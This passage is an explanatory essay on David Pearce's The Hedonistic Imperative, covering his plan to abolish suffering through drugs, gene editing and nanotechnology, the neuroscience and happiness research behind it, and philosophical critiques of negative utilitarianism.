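# David Pearce's The Hedonistic Imperative: the case for abolishing suffering through biotechnology

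## What does The Hedonistic Imperative propose?

*The Hedonistic Imperative*, by David Pearce (1995), is a manifesto for ending suffering by changing the biology that produces it. Pearce argues that people can and should use drugs, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) to eliminate unpleasant experience in every creature able to feel, human or not. He calls this the abolitionist project. It aims to end boredom, jealousy and ordinary low spirits as well as the pain of torture and toothache. He wants life to still have better and worse moments, but for even the worse ones to be pleasant.

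Pearce is a British philosopher born in 1959. He grew up in a vegetarian family in Surrey (Sosis and Pearce, *What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?*, 2022) and left Oxford without a degree. He publishes mostly on his own websites. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes using technology to overcome human biological limits.

### The text and its dates

Pearce told Plausible Futures that he had assumed his ideas were unpublishable until the World Wide Web came along. He put the manifesto online himself. He said in an interview with Timeship Buddha that he wrote it in late 1995, and in the Blog of the APA's *what its like to be a philosopher* (2023) that it took around six weeks. He had recently started taking selegiline, a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine in the brain, and it had lifted a melancholy that nothing else had helped. His first chapter opens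 with the family of drugs that selegiline belongs to. Pearce expects readers' verdicts on the project to depend largely on their mood when they read about it.

The Hedonistic Imperative has an introduction, four chapters titled "How", "Why", "When" and "Objections", and a short conclusion. "How" outlines the biology. "Why" presents the moral case, which is based partly on negative utilitarianism, the view that morality requires reducing suffering and gives no comparable weight to adding happiness. Pearce tells readers they can skip this chapter. "When" gives forecasts. In "Objections", the longest part, Pearce replies to 36 criticisms.

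Quotations from The Hedonistic Imperative can be hard to date. Pearce says in an opening note that he wrote it in 1995 and added only the replies to objections later. But the current edition's copyright line reads 1995/2015, and he seems to have made small changes to the main chapters too. In chapter 3 he expects scientists to map the human genome within the next few years, yet he has already mentioned "our 30,000 plus genes", a count that became current only with the draft genome of 2001. In Objection 25 he treats the genome as already decoded, and in Objection 36 he discusses the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. A quotation from the first three chapters therefore probably dates from 1995, while one from the replies may have been written a decade or more later. The replies are often more cautious than the chapters.

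Pearce is still engaged with the work. His website lists it first among his writings, and he answered questions about its foundations in Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025).

### What Pearce advocates and what he predicts

Pearce states his central claim most exactly under Objection 29, where he distinguishes what he advocates from what he predicts. He advocates abolishing all involuntary suffering, meaning any unpleasant experience, bodily or mental, that its subject has not chosen. He predicts that all suffering will be abolished, because he thinks people who can do without it will give it up, just as patients today accept an anaesthetic before major surgery. He is answering the objection that biotechnology cannot eradicate suffering if nobody has to be happy against their will, since some people will surely always choose to be miserable. If a few people did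 choose to stay melancholy, his prediction would be wrong, but the abolition he advocates could still be achieved.

Pearce argues that compulsion would defeat its own purpose, since even a hint of it distresses most people. This argument protects adults who are already alive, but it is less clear whether it protects anyone else. Animals and small children cannot give informed consent, and Pearce points out that people already override a sick child's refusal of medicine. He wonders whether a far more advanced intelligence might see adult humans the same way, but concludes that they should be left alone. He is tougher on parents, writing in chapter 3 that those who refuse gene therapy for a child likely to grow up depressive "may be open to accusations of child-abuse".

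### The evolutionary premise and the basic terms

Pearce argues that suffering is common because natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene, and a creature's comfort matters only so far as it affects that copying. An animal driven away from danger by pain, or towards food and mates by restlessness, tends to leave more offspring than a contented one. Sadness and anxiety are, in his words, "frequently good for our genes; they're just psychologically bad for us". In one of his examples, a man who once swore undying love to his partner leaves her and their teenage children to start a second family with a younger woman. This spreads his genes but makes several people suffer, possibly including him.

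Pearce draws two conclusions. The first is that political and economic reform cannot address the cause of most unhappiness, because it lies in the nervous system. The second is that the unpleasantness of pain may be unnecessary, since selection acts on what creatures do, and some other inner signal might produce the same behaviour. Evolution could not switch to such a signal if the intermediate steps were worse for survival, but a designer could skip them. The premise explains why pain spread, but it does not by itself establish that anything else could serve the same function, which is a question for biology.

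Most of Pearce's vocabulary describes how mood changes over time. A woman who wins a promotion, for example, might be elated for some weeks but feel much as she did before within a year. This tendency of mood to drift back towards its usual level after good or bad events is the hedonic treadmill. The usual level is her hedonic set-point, which is partly inherited and which Pearce compares to a thermostat setting.

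Recalibration would raise her set-point and leave her mood free to rise and fall around it. She would still prefer to get the promotion, but missing it would only feel less wonderful. Pearce calls these differences, all above neutral, gradients of bliss. He thinks they could guide a creature as well as pain does, because a nervous system needs to register changes for better or worse, whatever the absolute level. Paradise engineering is his term for designing nervous systems whose ordinary state is intense well-being. Wireheading, by contrast, is direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, which would keep the woman delighted regardless of what happened at work or whether she went.

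### Two forerunners

In Objection 24, Pearce answers the objection that humanity would get stuck under his proposal. He names two "immediate intellectual antecedents" that readers confuse with it, both of which suggest a species that has stopped progressing. One is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers keep the population docile with a drug called soma. The other is the laboratory rat with an electrode in its reward system, which will press a lever to stimulate itself for days and ignore food, sleep and sex.

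Pearce replies that raising dopamine function strengthens motivation and widens the range of things a creature finds worth doing, so happier people would explore more. In Objection 17, he adds, against Huxley, that low mood goes with submission in social animals, so a cheerful population should be harder to dominate. He admits that accounts linking one brain chemical to one behaviour badly distort the truth.

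Pearce's proposal is closer to the wireheaded rat than it first appears. In the introduction, he calls wireheading a legitimate lifestyle choice, though only one of many. In Objection 34, he describes gradients of bliss as "a more practical stopgap" than constant bliss, because uniformly happy beings would be out-reproduced. He expects gradients for the foreseeable future but leaves open whether our remote descendants will tolerate dips of any kind.

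### Three tools

The manifesto's abstract mentions only genetic engineering and nanotechnology, yet drugs fill much of chapters 1 and 3. In his reply to Objection 25, Pearce explains that drugs are a stopgap. The same genes have different effects in different environments, so working out which combinations make for a happy person will be slow, and people now alive want relief before then.

Pearce's model for a drug that lastingly lifts mood is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium in the early 1950s. After a few weeks, many of the patients became exceptionally happy, and they did not need ever larger doses to stay that way. Street drugs such as cocaine, he says, provoke counter-reactions in the brain, so their long-term effect is nearly the opposite of what the user wanted. He also considers iproniazid's delay an advantage. He argues that nicotine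 is addictive because the reward arrives about seven seconds after people inhale, and that crack would do far less damage if its rush came ten days late. The sanatorium story is weak evidence that a drug can lastingly lift mood in healthy people, since it has no comparison group, and Pearce himself notes that most current antidepressants only modestly outperform a placebo.

Pearce proposes using genetic engineering to make the change permanent. Doctors would alter the body cells of living patients and, more importantly, the germ line (eggs, sperm and embryos), so that children inherit the changes. Prospective parents would choose their child's hedonic set-point, the level of happiness to which a person tends to return. Pearce suggests starting with gene variants found in hyperthymic people, who are consistently cheerful without being manic. Once this temperament is the norm, he expects drugs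 to become redundant or to remain in use for exploring consciousness.

Nanotechnology is for the creatures that neither drugs nor ordinary genetic work can easily get to. In Objection 30 Pearce says that foreseeable genetic techniques could redesign the higher vertebrates, but that suffering would persist in places like the oceans. He expects people to have, within a few centuries, self-replicating microscopic robots able to rebuild the marine ecosystem, and concedes that this sounds like "the wildest science fantasy". When he wrote the manifesto, doctors already prescribed mood drugs and had begun trials of gene therapy. Nobody had a self-replicating nanorobot to improve on. So the part of the plan that has to work if *all* suffering is to end is also the most speculative part. (What he wants for wild animals in particular is a subject of its own.)

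### The timetable

Pearce gives several time-scales for abolishing suffering and says openly that they may be wrong. In the introduction, he allows "the next thousand years or so", which from 1995 means roughly the year 3000. In section 1.11, he writes that finishing by then may be technically feasible but is unlikely in practice. He predicts there that the last unpleasant experience on Earth will occur "well before the end of the fourth millennium", or well before the year 4000. Chapter 2 closes with "a few millennia at most", and in chapter 3 he supposes that recoding the genetic basis of mind and body could take hundreds of generations. At 25 years each, two hundred generations come to 5,000 years, though this recoding involves much more than removing pain.

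Pearce is more certain that suffering will end than about when. He predicts that the last unpleasant experience will happen at an exact, dateable moment, and may be a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate. He calls this one of his few precise and potentially falsifiable predictions, and compares it to the eradication of smallpox. The comparison makes the prediction seem easier to test than it is. Smallpox leaves visible marks, so health workers could search for victims village by village. To date the last pain in the sea, someone would need a reliable test for whether a given worm or mollusc feels anything.

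### What is supposed to drive the change

In chapter 3 Pearce lists seven social trends. He expects huge numbers of people to keep taking mood-changing chemicals, and a well-informed minority to do so much more skillfully, with drugs matched to their individual genomes. Societies will keep paying for genetic and reproductive research. He also expects the war on drugs to collapse, and doctors to treat more and more everyday unhappiness as a medical problem. Virtual reality will let billions of people live out their fantasies. Secularism and individualism will prevail over religious fundamentalism, and lifelong well-being will be considered a human right.

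Pearce expects some of these to reinforce one another. Once governments legalise drugs, they will want to regulate and tax them, and the public will press for safer products. Pharmaceutical companies profit from new diagnoses. Pearce imagines one called "hypo-hedonic disorder", which might cover another 30 to 40 per cent of the population. He welcomes this, since he thinks medicalisation is too limited and badly done. Biotechnology companies then sell parents ways to have happier children. In Objection 31 he adds that even ambitious parents who care mainly about success will choose a higher set-point over a lower one, because depressed children compete badly and are less rewarding to bring up. He grants that most parents will begin by choosing modest cheerfulness rather than bliss.

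In Objection 32, Pearce accepts that suffering will persist as long as people go on having children in the usual way. But he predicts that medicine will cure ageing, the planet will fill up, and societies will have to control births strictly, after which nobody will leave a child's genes to chance. He remarks that libertarians will find this as uncomfortable to read as he found it to write, and they should. His prediction that all suffering will end now depends on the end of ageing and on a degree of control over reproduction that is hard to reconcile with his assurance that no one will be coerced.

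Pearce expects virtual reality, one of the seven trends, to help by discrediting what he calls Peripheralism, the search for lasting happiness by changing circumstances instead of brains. Peripheralism is hard to refute because nobody's circumstances have ever been perfect; even a Roman emperor could not have everything he wanted. With perfect virtual reality, everyone could have any surroundings, body or adventure at little cost, but the hedonic treadmill would bring back boredom and anxiety. People would then see, he thinks, that their surroundings had never been the problem, and would turn to changing the brain's emotional machinery.

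Pearce considers two doubts about this. The first is that convincing simulation needs too much computing power. He replies that processors keep getting faster and that most people's favourite fantasies are not visually demanding. The second is that people will never settle in simulated worlds because those worlds are not real. Pearce answers that audiences enjoy plays and thrillers they know to be fiction, and he recalls his own jealousy when a video-game hedgehog took up his friends' attention. But he also allows that discontented people could blame their discontent on the simulation's unreality, which weakens his argument more than he admits. Believers in Peripheralism who were miserable even in a perfect simulation could still think they lacked the real thing, so the experiment would not refute their view as it was supposed to.

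## Could people live without suffering and still function?

Pearce relies on "gradients of bliss", or differences in how good people feel, to keep them able to look after themselves without suffering. Someone who feels wonderful at a party and slightly less wonderful outside in the rain still has a reason to go back in. In section 1.12, he considers the objection that the lesser pleasure would then be a form of suffering. He answers that the lesser of two pleasures is not painful, just as the milder of two pains is not pleasant.

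An invented example shows how this is meant to work. Suppose a woman's moods run from -10 to +10. Holding a hot pan would feel like -8, a tedious meeting -1, a walk +3 and dinner with friends +6. If every mood rose by 15 points, her range would be +5 to +25, and the pan would feel like +7, the meeting +14, the walk +18 and the dinner +21. She would still prefer the dinner to the walk by three points, and she would still put down the pan. Her attitude to risk would also stay the same. A coin toss between the dinner and the pan would average +14 instead of -1, but she would still prefer the walk by four points.

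The comparison with dreamless sleep does change, because dreamless sleep involves no mood and stays at 0 on both scales. The woman used to prefer being unconscious to holding the pan. Now she would rather hold it, and Pearce would count that as success.

### What could go wrong with the shift

The brain may limit how good a mood can get. If the woman's moods cannot go above +10, an engineer who wants them all to be pleasant has to squeeze the old range into the space between +5 and +10, which cuts every difference to a quarter of its size. The dinner now beats the walk by only 0.75, so if her moods also vary at random by a point or so, she will often choose the wrong one. In Objection 34, Pearce says that even very subtle gradients would not leave people paralysed between two options, because happy people tend to be decisive. But being decisive would not stop her from choosing the wrong option.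 Pearce's better answer is to raise the upper limit on mood, and much of his biology aims at that.

A harder problem is that suffering may do something that a dip in pleasure cannot. Pain makes a hot pan feel worse than a cool one, but it also interrupts whatever a person is doing and is very difficult to ignore. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a fall in pleasure from 22 to 7 would do the same. In Objection 3, Pearce points to simple robots that learn to avoid damage, presumably without feeling anything. He suggests copying them by fitting people with artificial damage sensors, or by rerouting the nerves that signal injury to cells that produce less pleasure than neighbouring cells. Infants would then learn to protect themselves by seeking pleasure.

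The robots are weaker evidence than they look, because they are evidence only that a machine can detect damage (nociception) without feeling pain. A brain may not be able to, and Pearce himself thinks that carbon-based nervous systems differ from silicon in ways that matter for feeling. He makes a large concession on this point in Objection 26, and nothing else in the manifesto removes it. His argument there relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so that a different inner state could do the same job. But he allows that functionalism may be wrong and that felt unpleasantness may "prove functionally indispensable" for some acts of judgement or self-examination. People who valued those abilities more than an end to suffering would then have a reason to reject the project.

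Pearce has a stronger case for rejecting uniform bliss, at least for now. In Objection 28 he argues that uniformly blissful creatures would leave fewer offspring because constant euphoria gives them no motive to do or learn anything, least of all to raise children. But the same argument applies, more weakly, to any compressed or dulled gradients of well-being. If cheerful people were even slightly worse at noticing danger, selection would work against them too, unless parents deliberately kept choosing genes for cheerfulness. Pearce admits that his case here is "scenario-spinning, not true game-theoretic modelling".

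### The proposed biology

The plan starts from iproniazid, the tuberculosis drug that cheered up sanatorium patients. It raises levels of the signalling chemicals dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline by blocking monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks them down. Patients' moods took time to lift, which Pearce attributes to nerve cells slowly adjusting their receptors, the molecules that pick up the signals. He wants drugs that push this adjustment further.

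He then turns to the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and other areas involved in reward. By his count it has only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons, and more than a tenth of dopamine neurons die in each decade of adult life. The surviving cells also have receptors that detect the dopamine they release and reduce further release. Pearce therefore proposes adding cells and weakening this feedback, to produce a "modest initial hundredfold" increase in the capacity for well-being. He recognises that cells multiplying without control would form a tumour, and that too much stimulation of some dopamine receptors is associated with psychosis.

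For that reason he would also raise serotonin function. His model is MDMA (ecstasy), which releases a great deal of serotonin and a little dopamine and makes people feel trusting and affectionate for a few hours. He does not recommend the drug itself, which he says damages serotonin nerve endings. He proposes a slow-acting mixture that would imitate its effects safely until genetic engineers could make them permanent. The engineers would also remove some of the chemicals involved in pain, such as substance P and bradykinin.

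In Objection 2, Pearce considers whether the brain could sustain a life without suffering. He replies that emotion depends on fairly simple, ancient circuits, and that experimenters can already use drugs to keep animals in despair, so they should be able to raise mood as well. This inference is weak because breaking a regulated system is usually easier than improving it. Progress with drugs has also been slow. Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) acknowledges that no drug licensed for depression reliably produces any kind of permanent bliss.

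### Wanting is not liking

The plan's reliance on dopamine raises a more specific difficulty. When a rat presses a lever to stimulate its own brain, this shows only that it wants the stimulation, not that it enjoys it. Pearce reads the rat as an animal in heaven. He says in Objection 8 that such experiments confirm that happiness "never palls", and in section 1.1 he takes them to show that abolishing unpleasant experience is biologically feasible.

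The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes them as saying that wanting depends on large and robust systems that include mesolimbic dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, fragile ones and "is not dependent on dopamine". In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge suggests that this difference may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

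To measure liking separately from how hard an animal works for something, researchers watch how it reacts to tastes. Rats that taste sugar stick out their tongues in rhythm and lick their paws, while bitter tastes make them gape and shake their heads. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, trickled weak sugar solution into rats' mouths for a minute and counted these reactions frame by frame on video. Before each test they injected a tiny amount of a drug, or a drug-free solution for comparison, into one of two neighbouring parts of the olfactory tubercle, a reward area at the base of the brain. They tried a drug that acts on opioid receptors, the brain chemical orexin, and a drug that mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA. All three increased liking when injected into the inner front part (13 rats). None did in the outer front part (12 rats), where the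 opioid slightly reduced it. The drugs produced no signs of pleasure until the sugar arrived, so they made a pleasant taste more pleasant but did not create pleasure on their own.

This is a problem for the early chapters. More dopamine neurons with weaker inhibition might well give people more drive, as Pearce says, but that drive could feel like craving. The sites that amplify pleasure are small, and the same drug can have the opposite effect a short distance away, so enriching the whole pathway is a poor way to target them. Pearce could revise his argument using points he already makes. He says in section 1.2 that dopamine is not a "pleasure molecule", he includes opioid pathways in his redesign, and in Objection 34 he describes dopamine wanting and opioid liking as systems that engineers could in principle separate. But he does not use this distinction to reinterpret the rat example.

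The same research also helps Pearce's case. Berridge argues that hunger and thirst work mainly by making food and water more attractive, and much less by being unpleasant. If so, a good deal of ordinary motivation already depends on differences in how attractive things are, and a creature might not need to feel bad in order to look for food.

### The treadmill and the set-point

A higher mood is worth little if it drifts back down, and The Hedonistic Imperative gives conflicting accounts of how to prevent this. Pearce begins Chapter 1 by calling for sabotage of the feedback mechanisms behind the hedonic treadmill, and he ends his reply to Objection 2 by promising that genetic engineers will have "dismantled" the treadmill for ever. Yet in section 1.4 he expects "a robust network of homeostatic mechanisms" to hold our descendants at very high set-points, and in Objection 34 he writes of recalibrating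 the scale.

Recalibrating the hedonic treadmill and dismantling it are different projects. Suppose a woman's usual mood is 2, and half of any departure from it disappears each week. A promotion lifts her to 10, and over the next three weeks she drops to 6, 4 and 3. Recalibration would raise her usual mood to 17 but keep the weekly halving, so the same promotion would take her to 25, and she would then drop to 21, 19 and 18. Dismantling the treadmill would remove the halving, so she would stay at 10 until her next piece of luck raised her mood further. After a few good years she would be at the top of her range, where good news could no longer improve her mood, and a few bad years would leave her at the bottom.

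Gradients of bliss therefore need a hedonic treadmill, a mechanism that returns people to a baseline mood. Read charitably, Pearce wants to keep such a mechanism but raise today's low baseline, and in Objection 8 he says that engineers would replace the mechanisms of habituation as well as disable them. But he also says there that every second of life could have the thrill of witnessing the Creation. If everything felt new, people could no longer use the feeling of newness to recognize what is new.

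Psychologists arrived at the two ideas separately. Pearce credits the treadmill to Michael Eysenck, but the usual source is a 1971 theoretical chapter by Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell. According to *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, they compared emotion to smell. People get used to new circumstances and return to neutral, just as they soon stop noticing a perfume. The theory concerned the process of adaptation, and the neutral point was the same for everyone.

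The idea of a partly inherited set-point owes more to Lykken and Tellegen (1996), in *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon*. They gave a well-being questionnaire to several thousand middle-aged twins found through birth records. Education, family income, social class, marriage and religious commitment each explained no more than about 3 per cent of the differences in well-being, while genetic differences explained 44 to 52 per cent. Because a single questionnaire also picks up passing moods, they retested smaller groups after four and a half and ten years, and estimated that the heritability of the stable part of well-being approached 80 per cent. More recent estimates are lower. *Swedish Well-Being* (2026) puts the usual estimate at 30 to 40 per cent for well-being and 60 to 70 per cent for its stable part.

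Heritability measures how much genes account for differences between people in a given population. A figure of 80 per cent does not mean that 80 per cent of anyone's happiness is fixed, and it cannot be used to predict what a new drug or way of living could do. *Swedish Well-Being* also reports research in which the genetic influences on well-being overlapped almost entirely with those on personality traits such as neuroticism and extraversion. Parents who chose a higher set-point for a child would probably also be choosing a different temperament.

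Later research has weakened the treadmill theory. In 2006, Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon reviewed the evidence and proposed five revisions: most people's usual mood is above neutral, set-points vary between people, one person can have several (for pleasant feelings and for life satisfaction, say), set-points can change, and some people adapt much more than others. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* quotes Lucas: "Happiness levels do change, adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter". Losing a job or getting divorced may lower people's usual satisfaction for a long time, whereas they tend to recover from misfortunes they had no part in causing, according to studies reviewed in *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*.

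Using the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual survey of the same households since 1984, Bruce Headey found that people's life goals, religious practice and choice of activities were associated with lasting rises and falls in satisfaction. An AI-assisted essay, *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*, uses Headey's work to argue that Pearce is in a bind, because he needs a set-point that circumstances can't move but genes can. These requirements are largely compatible, since a set-point could resist changes in circumstances and still depend on genes. The essay is right, though, that Headey's findings weaken the case against Peripheralism. The findings are observational, and happier people may choose different goals. But if even part of the effect is causal, changing how people live can produce some of the lasting gains in happiness that Pearce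 thinks only biology can deliver.

### People who feel little or no pain

A few people already live with much less pain than the rest of us. The best known is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a thumb operation that patients normally find very painful. She told doctors about a lifetime of painless cuts, burns and dental work. She scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and 0 on one for depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

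Cameron has a common genetic variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. She is also missing about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four comparison subjects. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, cut the same stretch of DNA out of human kidney cells, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. This makes it much more likely that the deletion is a cause of her insensitivity to pain.

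Cameron's case shows that a person can have very little pain or anxiety and still marry, bring up two children and be cheerful and active in her late sixties. But one case can't show what would usually happen, because people with the same deletion who died young of an unnoticed injury would never have reached the researchers. Habib and colleagues also report that she often smelled her burning flesh before she noticed a burn, that her hip joint had degenerated badly without hurting, and that she loses words in mid-sentence. She can still suffer, since a single dose of morphine after her hip replacement left her vomiting for two days.

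People who feel no pain at all do worse. In 2006 the geneticist James Cox and his colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan. Mutations in the gene SCN9A had disabled a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. The children could feel touch and warmth, but they had all bitten their lips or tongues badly when small, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. The boy who first drew the researchers' attention used to put knives through his arms as street theatre, and he died after jumping off a roof.

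Neither Cameron nor these children are quite what Pearce proposes, because their warning signals are weak or missing. In the hot-pan example, Pearce wants a person whose mood drops from 22 to 7 the moment she touches the metal, whereas Cameron's may not have dropped until she smelled something. The cases show why a warning signal matters, but they don't settle whether a drop from one pleasant state to another would be a strong enough signal.

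### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Drug companies have tried for two decades to produce biology like Cameron's, mostly without knowing about her. Mikaeili and colleagues wrote in 2023 that none of the many drugs that block FAAH had passed human trials and entered clinical use. One failed to relieve arthritis pain in the knee. Another, BIA 10-2474, caused fatal brain damage, which later research traced to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

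The SCN9A route has gone better. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine, a non-opioid painkiller, for moderate to severe short-term pain in adults. It blocks a channel related to the one those children lacked. In its main trials, on patients recovering from bunion and tummy-tuck surgery, it relieved pain better than a placebo but no better than a standard combination of an opioid and paracetamol. It is useful for short-term pain, but that is far from changing anyone's set-point.

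Companies in the United States also sell embryo screening for traits that many genes influence. Parents undergoing IVF get a score for each embryo, which adds up the small effects of thousands of variants, and can choose the embryo with the best score. This could not yet do much for mood. If a score explains a share R² of the differences between people, picking the best of five embryos gains on average about 1.16 × √(R²/2) standard deviations. If R² for well-being is 1 per cent, the gain is 0.08 of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of people's usual moods is about two points on the scale used earlier, that is 0.16 of a point, compared with the 15 points in the example. Even if R² were 10 per cent, the gain would be only about half a point.

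Gene editing could in principle go further, because it is not limited to the variants the two parents carry. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a dangerous metabolic disease by correcting one faulty gene in his liver, a change his own children would not inherit. A set-point depends on thousands of variants, so an editor would have no single gene to correct.

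The FAAH region is an exception, since one deletion and one common variant seem to account for most of Cameron's condition. Someone could try to give both to an embryo. But genes that affect mood and pain tend to have other effects too. In Objection 35, Pearce describes mice bred with an extra copy of a gene that improved their memory, which were also chronically more sensitive to pain. A child edited to be like Cameron might share her good temper, but would probably also suffer burns as she does.

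## Why does Pearce say suffering should be abolished, and do his arguments hold?

In chapter 2, Pearce argues that abolishing suffering would give people what they already want, that morality requires it, and that this moral claim is objectively true. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

### What people already want

The practical argument has three premises. People spend much of their lives trying to be happy, changes in their circumstances don't keep them happy for long, and changes in their biology would. Anyone who wants to be happy should therefore want their biology changed, unless there is a moral objection. Research on happiness set-points only partly supports the second and third premises. The first premise is a form of psychological hedonism, the claim that people act to gain pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones.

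Pearce claims that people always choose the action they find most satisfying to think about, and his main evidence is introspection. He says he has never caught himself doing otherwise, and he assumes that other people are built the same way. He applies this even to self-sacrifice, suggesting that people who die for their country find the image of dying for others more satisfying than the image of living on.

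But being moved by a pleasant thought is different from aiming at pleasure. Suppose a mother saves for her daughter's education because she loves the thought of her daughter graduating. She wants her daughter to actually graduate, and would turn down a pill that made her falsely believe it had happened. Joseph Butler argued similarly in his sermons of 1726 that much of our pleasure comes from getting things we already wanted for their own sake. Everything Pearce observes in himself is also true of the mother, yet changing her brain would not be a better way to get what she wants.

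Pearce also argues that heroin's power to corrupt even saintly people shows that everyone seeks the same brain states by different routes. Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking suggests another explanation. If a drug can make people crave something they barely enjoy, addiction is evidence that drugs can take over motivation, but little evidence of what people wanted before they took them.

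Robert Nozick devised the best-known counterexample to hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined scientists offering to float a man in a tank and stimulate his brain so that he seems to write a great novel or make a friend. The man would choose his experiences two years at a time and believe they were real while in the tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

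Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay, compared with 87 per cent of those told they were really prisoners. People's reluctance to enter the machine may therefore come partly from attachment to whatever life they already have. Still, about half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to leave, which is hard to explain if people care only about how they feel.

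Pearce doesn't need to win this dispute over psychological hedonism. His opening note calls it a "trite everyday rule of thumb", and in section 2.5 he says that a goal is worth pursuing efficiently even if people have it only some of the time. Recalibration also wouldn't put anyone in Nozick's experience machine, since a mother with a higher set-point would still have a real daughter who really graduated. The machine is a problem for wireheading and for virtual reality combined with engineered euphoria, which Pearce calls an "awesomely good prospect", but not for recalibration, his main proposal.

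But the weaker premise, that happiness is one goal among several, doesn't support Pearce's claim that only moral considerations could justify refusing to change one's biology. The other goals can also count against the change, and they need not be moral. A novelist, for example, might refuse because she suspects that a sunnier temperament would spoil her books.

### Negative utilitarianism

Pearce's moral argument is that only reducing suffering has moral value in the strict sense, and only a change in biology can eliminate suffering, so people ought to make that change as soon as they can. He supports the first premise by saying no amount of happiness for some creatures can justify the horrors of Auschwitz for others. He adds that his readers probably feel all right, and that people in a tolerable mood cannot properly remember or imagine agony.

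Pearce accepts that if nothing else could end suffering, his position "morally obligates bringing the world to an end". R. N. Smart had already used this consequence to attack the view in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a duty to use it. The philosopher Simon Knutsson traces the argument back to 1955, when Ingemar Hedenius made it in Swedish against his own moral theory.

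Pearce's condition, that nothing else could end suffering, doesn't make the consequence harmless, even if biotechnology can end suffering, as he thinks. Someone who wants to minimise suffering must also count the suffering that occurs before the programme succeeds. Suppose the world contains one unit of suffering a year, and Pearce's programme reduces this steadily to zero over a thousand years. That leaves 500 units still to come. A weapon that painlessly ended all sentient life today would leave none, so a negative utilitarian would have to prefer it even if the programme were certain to succeed. Nobody has such a weapon, and trying to build one would cause terror and pain, which gives a negative utilitarian good reason not to try. This reason is uncomfortable because it would disappear if the weapon worked. Even BLTC Research, Pearce's own network of websites, acknowledges that people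 commonly take this implication as a refutation.

One reply is that ordinary utilitarians have the same problem. Knutsson (2016) takes this view, according to an abstract in *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness would also have to kill everyone painlessly if happier beings could take their place. This is a fair answer to a utilitarian critic, but not to a reader who finds both conclusions monstrous. It is also awkward for Pearce, because the blissful descendants he envisions are the sort of beings who might replace us.

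Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), argues against several forms of negative utilitarianism. He takes Pearce to hold that happiness can make up for small amounts of suffering but not for the worst. Section 2.7 of the manifesto takes a stricter view, that pleasure has no inherent moral value. Against this, Ord imagines a joyful world without suffering that is about to lose nearly everything good, leaving its people only piped music and potatoes. Pearce could reply that the loss matters in some non-moral way, because he doesn't deny that happiness has value. But that reply implies that a man who could save that world with a phone call, and doesn't bother, has done nothing wrong.

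The milder view that Ord attributes to Pearce has a different problem. Suppose a hundred barely noticeable steps lead from a pinprick to agony, and each step at most doubles how bad the pain is. Agony is then at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as bad as a pinprick. If one happy year makes up for a pinprick, some enormous number of happy years makes up for agony. To avoid this conclusion, Pearce would have to say that one tiny increase in pain, or one more pinprick, makes things infinitely worse, or that extra happiness eventually stops adding value. Ord finds all three implausible but can imagine someone accepting one of them.

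He thinks a third argument is harder to answer. Suppose everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts three times as much morally as happiness, the trade has a value of 10 − 15 = −5, so it is wrong under the theory even though it leaves everyone better off.

Knutsson complains that Ord's essay makes strong claims without telling readers about published work that challenges them. In its *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), the Center for Reducing Suffering accuses Ord of misrepresenting Karl Popper, whose remarks in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* inspired negative utilitarianism. Ord says Popper told Smart that he had only meant to offer a rule of thumb for public policy.

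### Can other moral views support the project?

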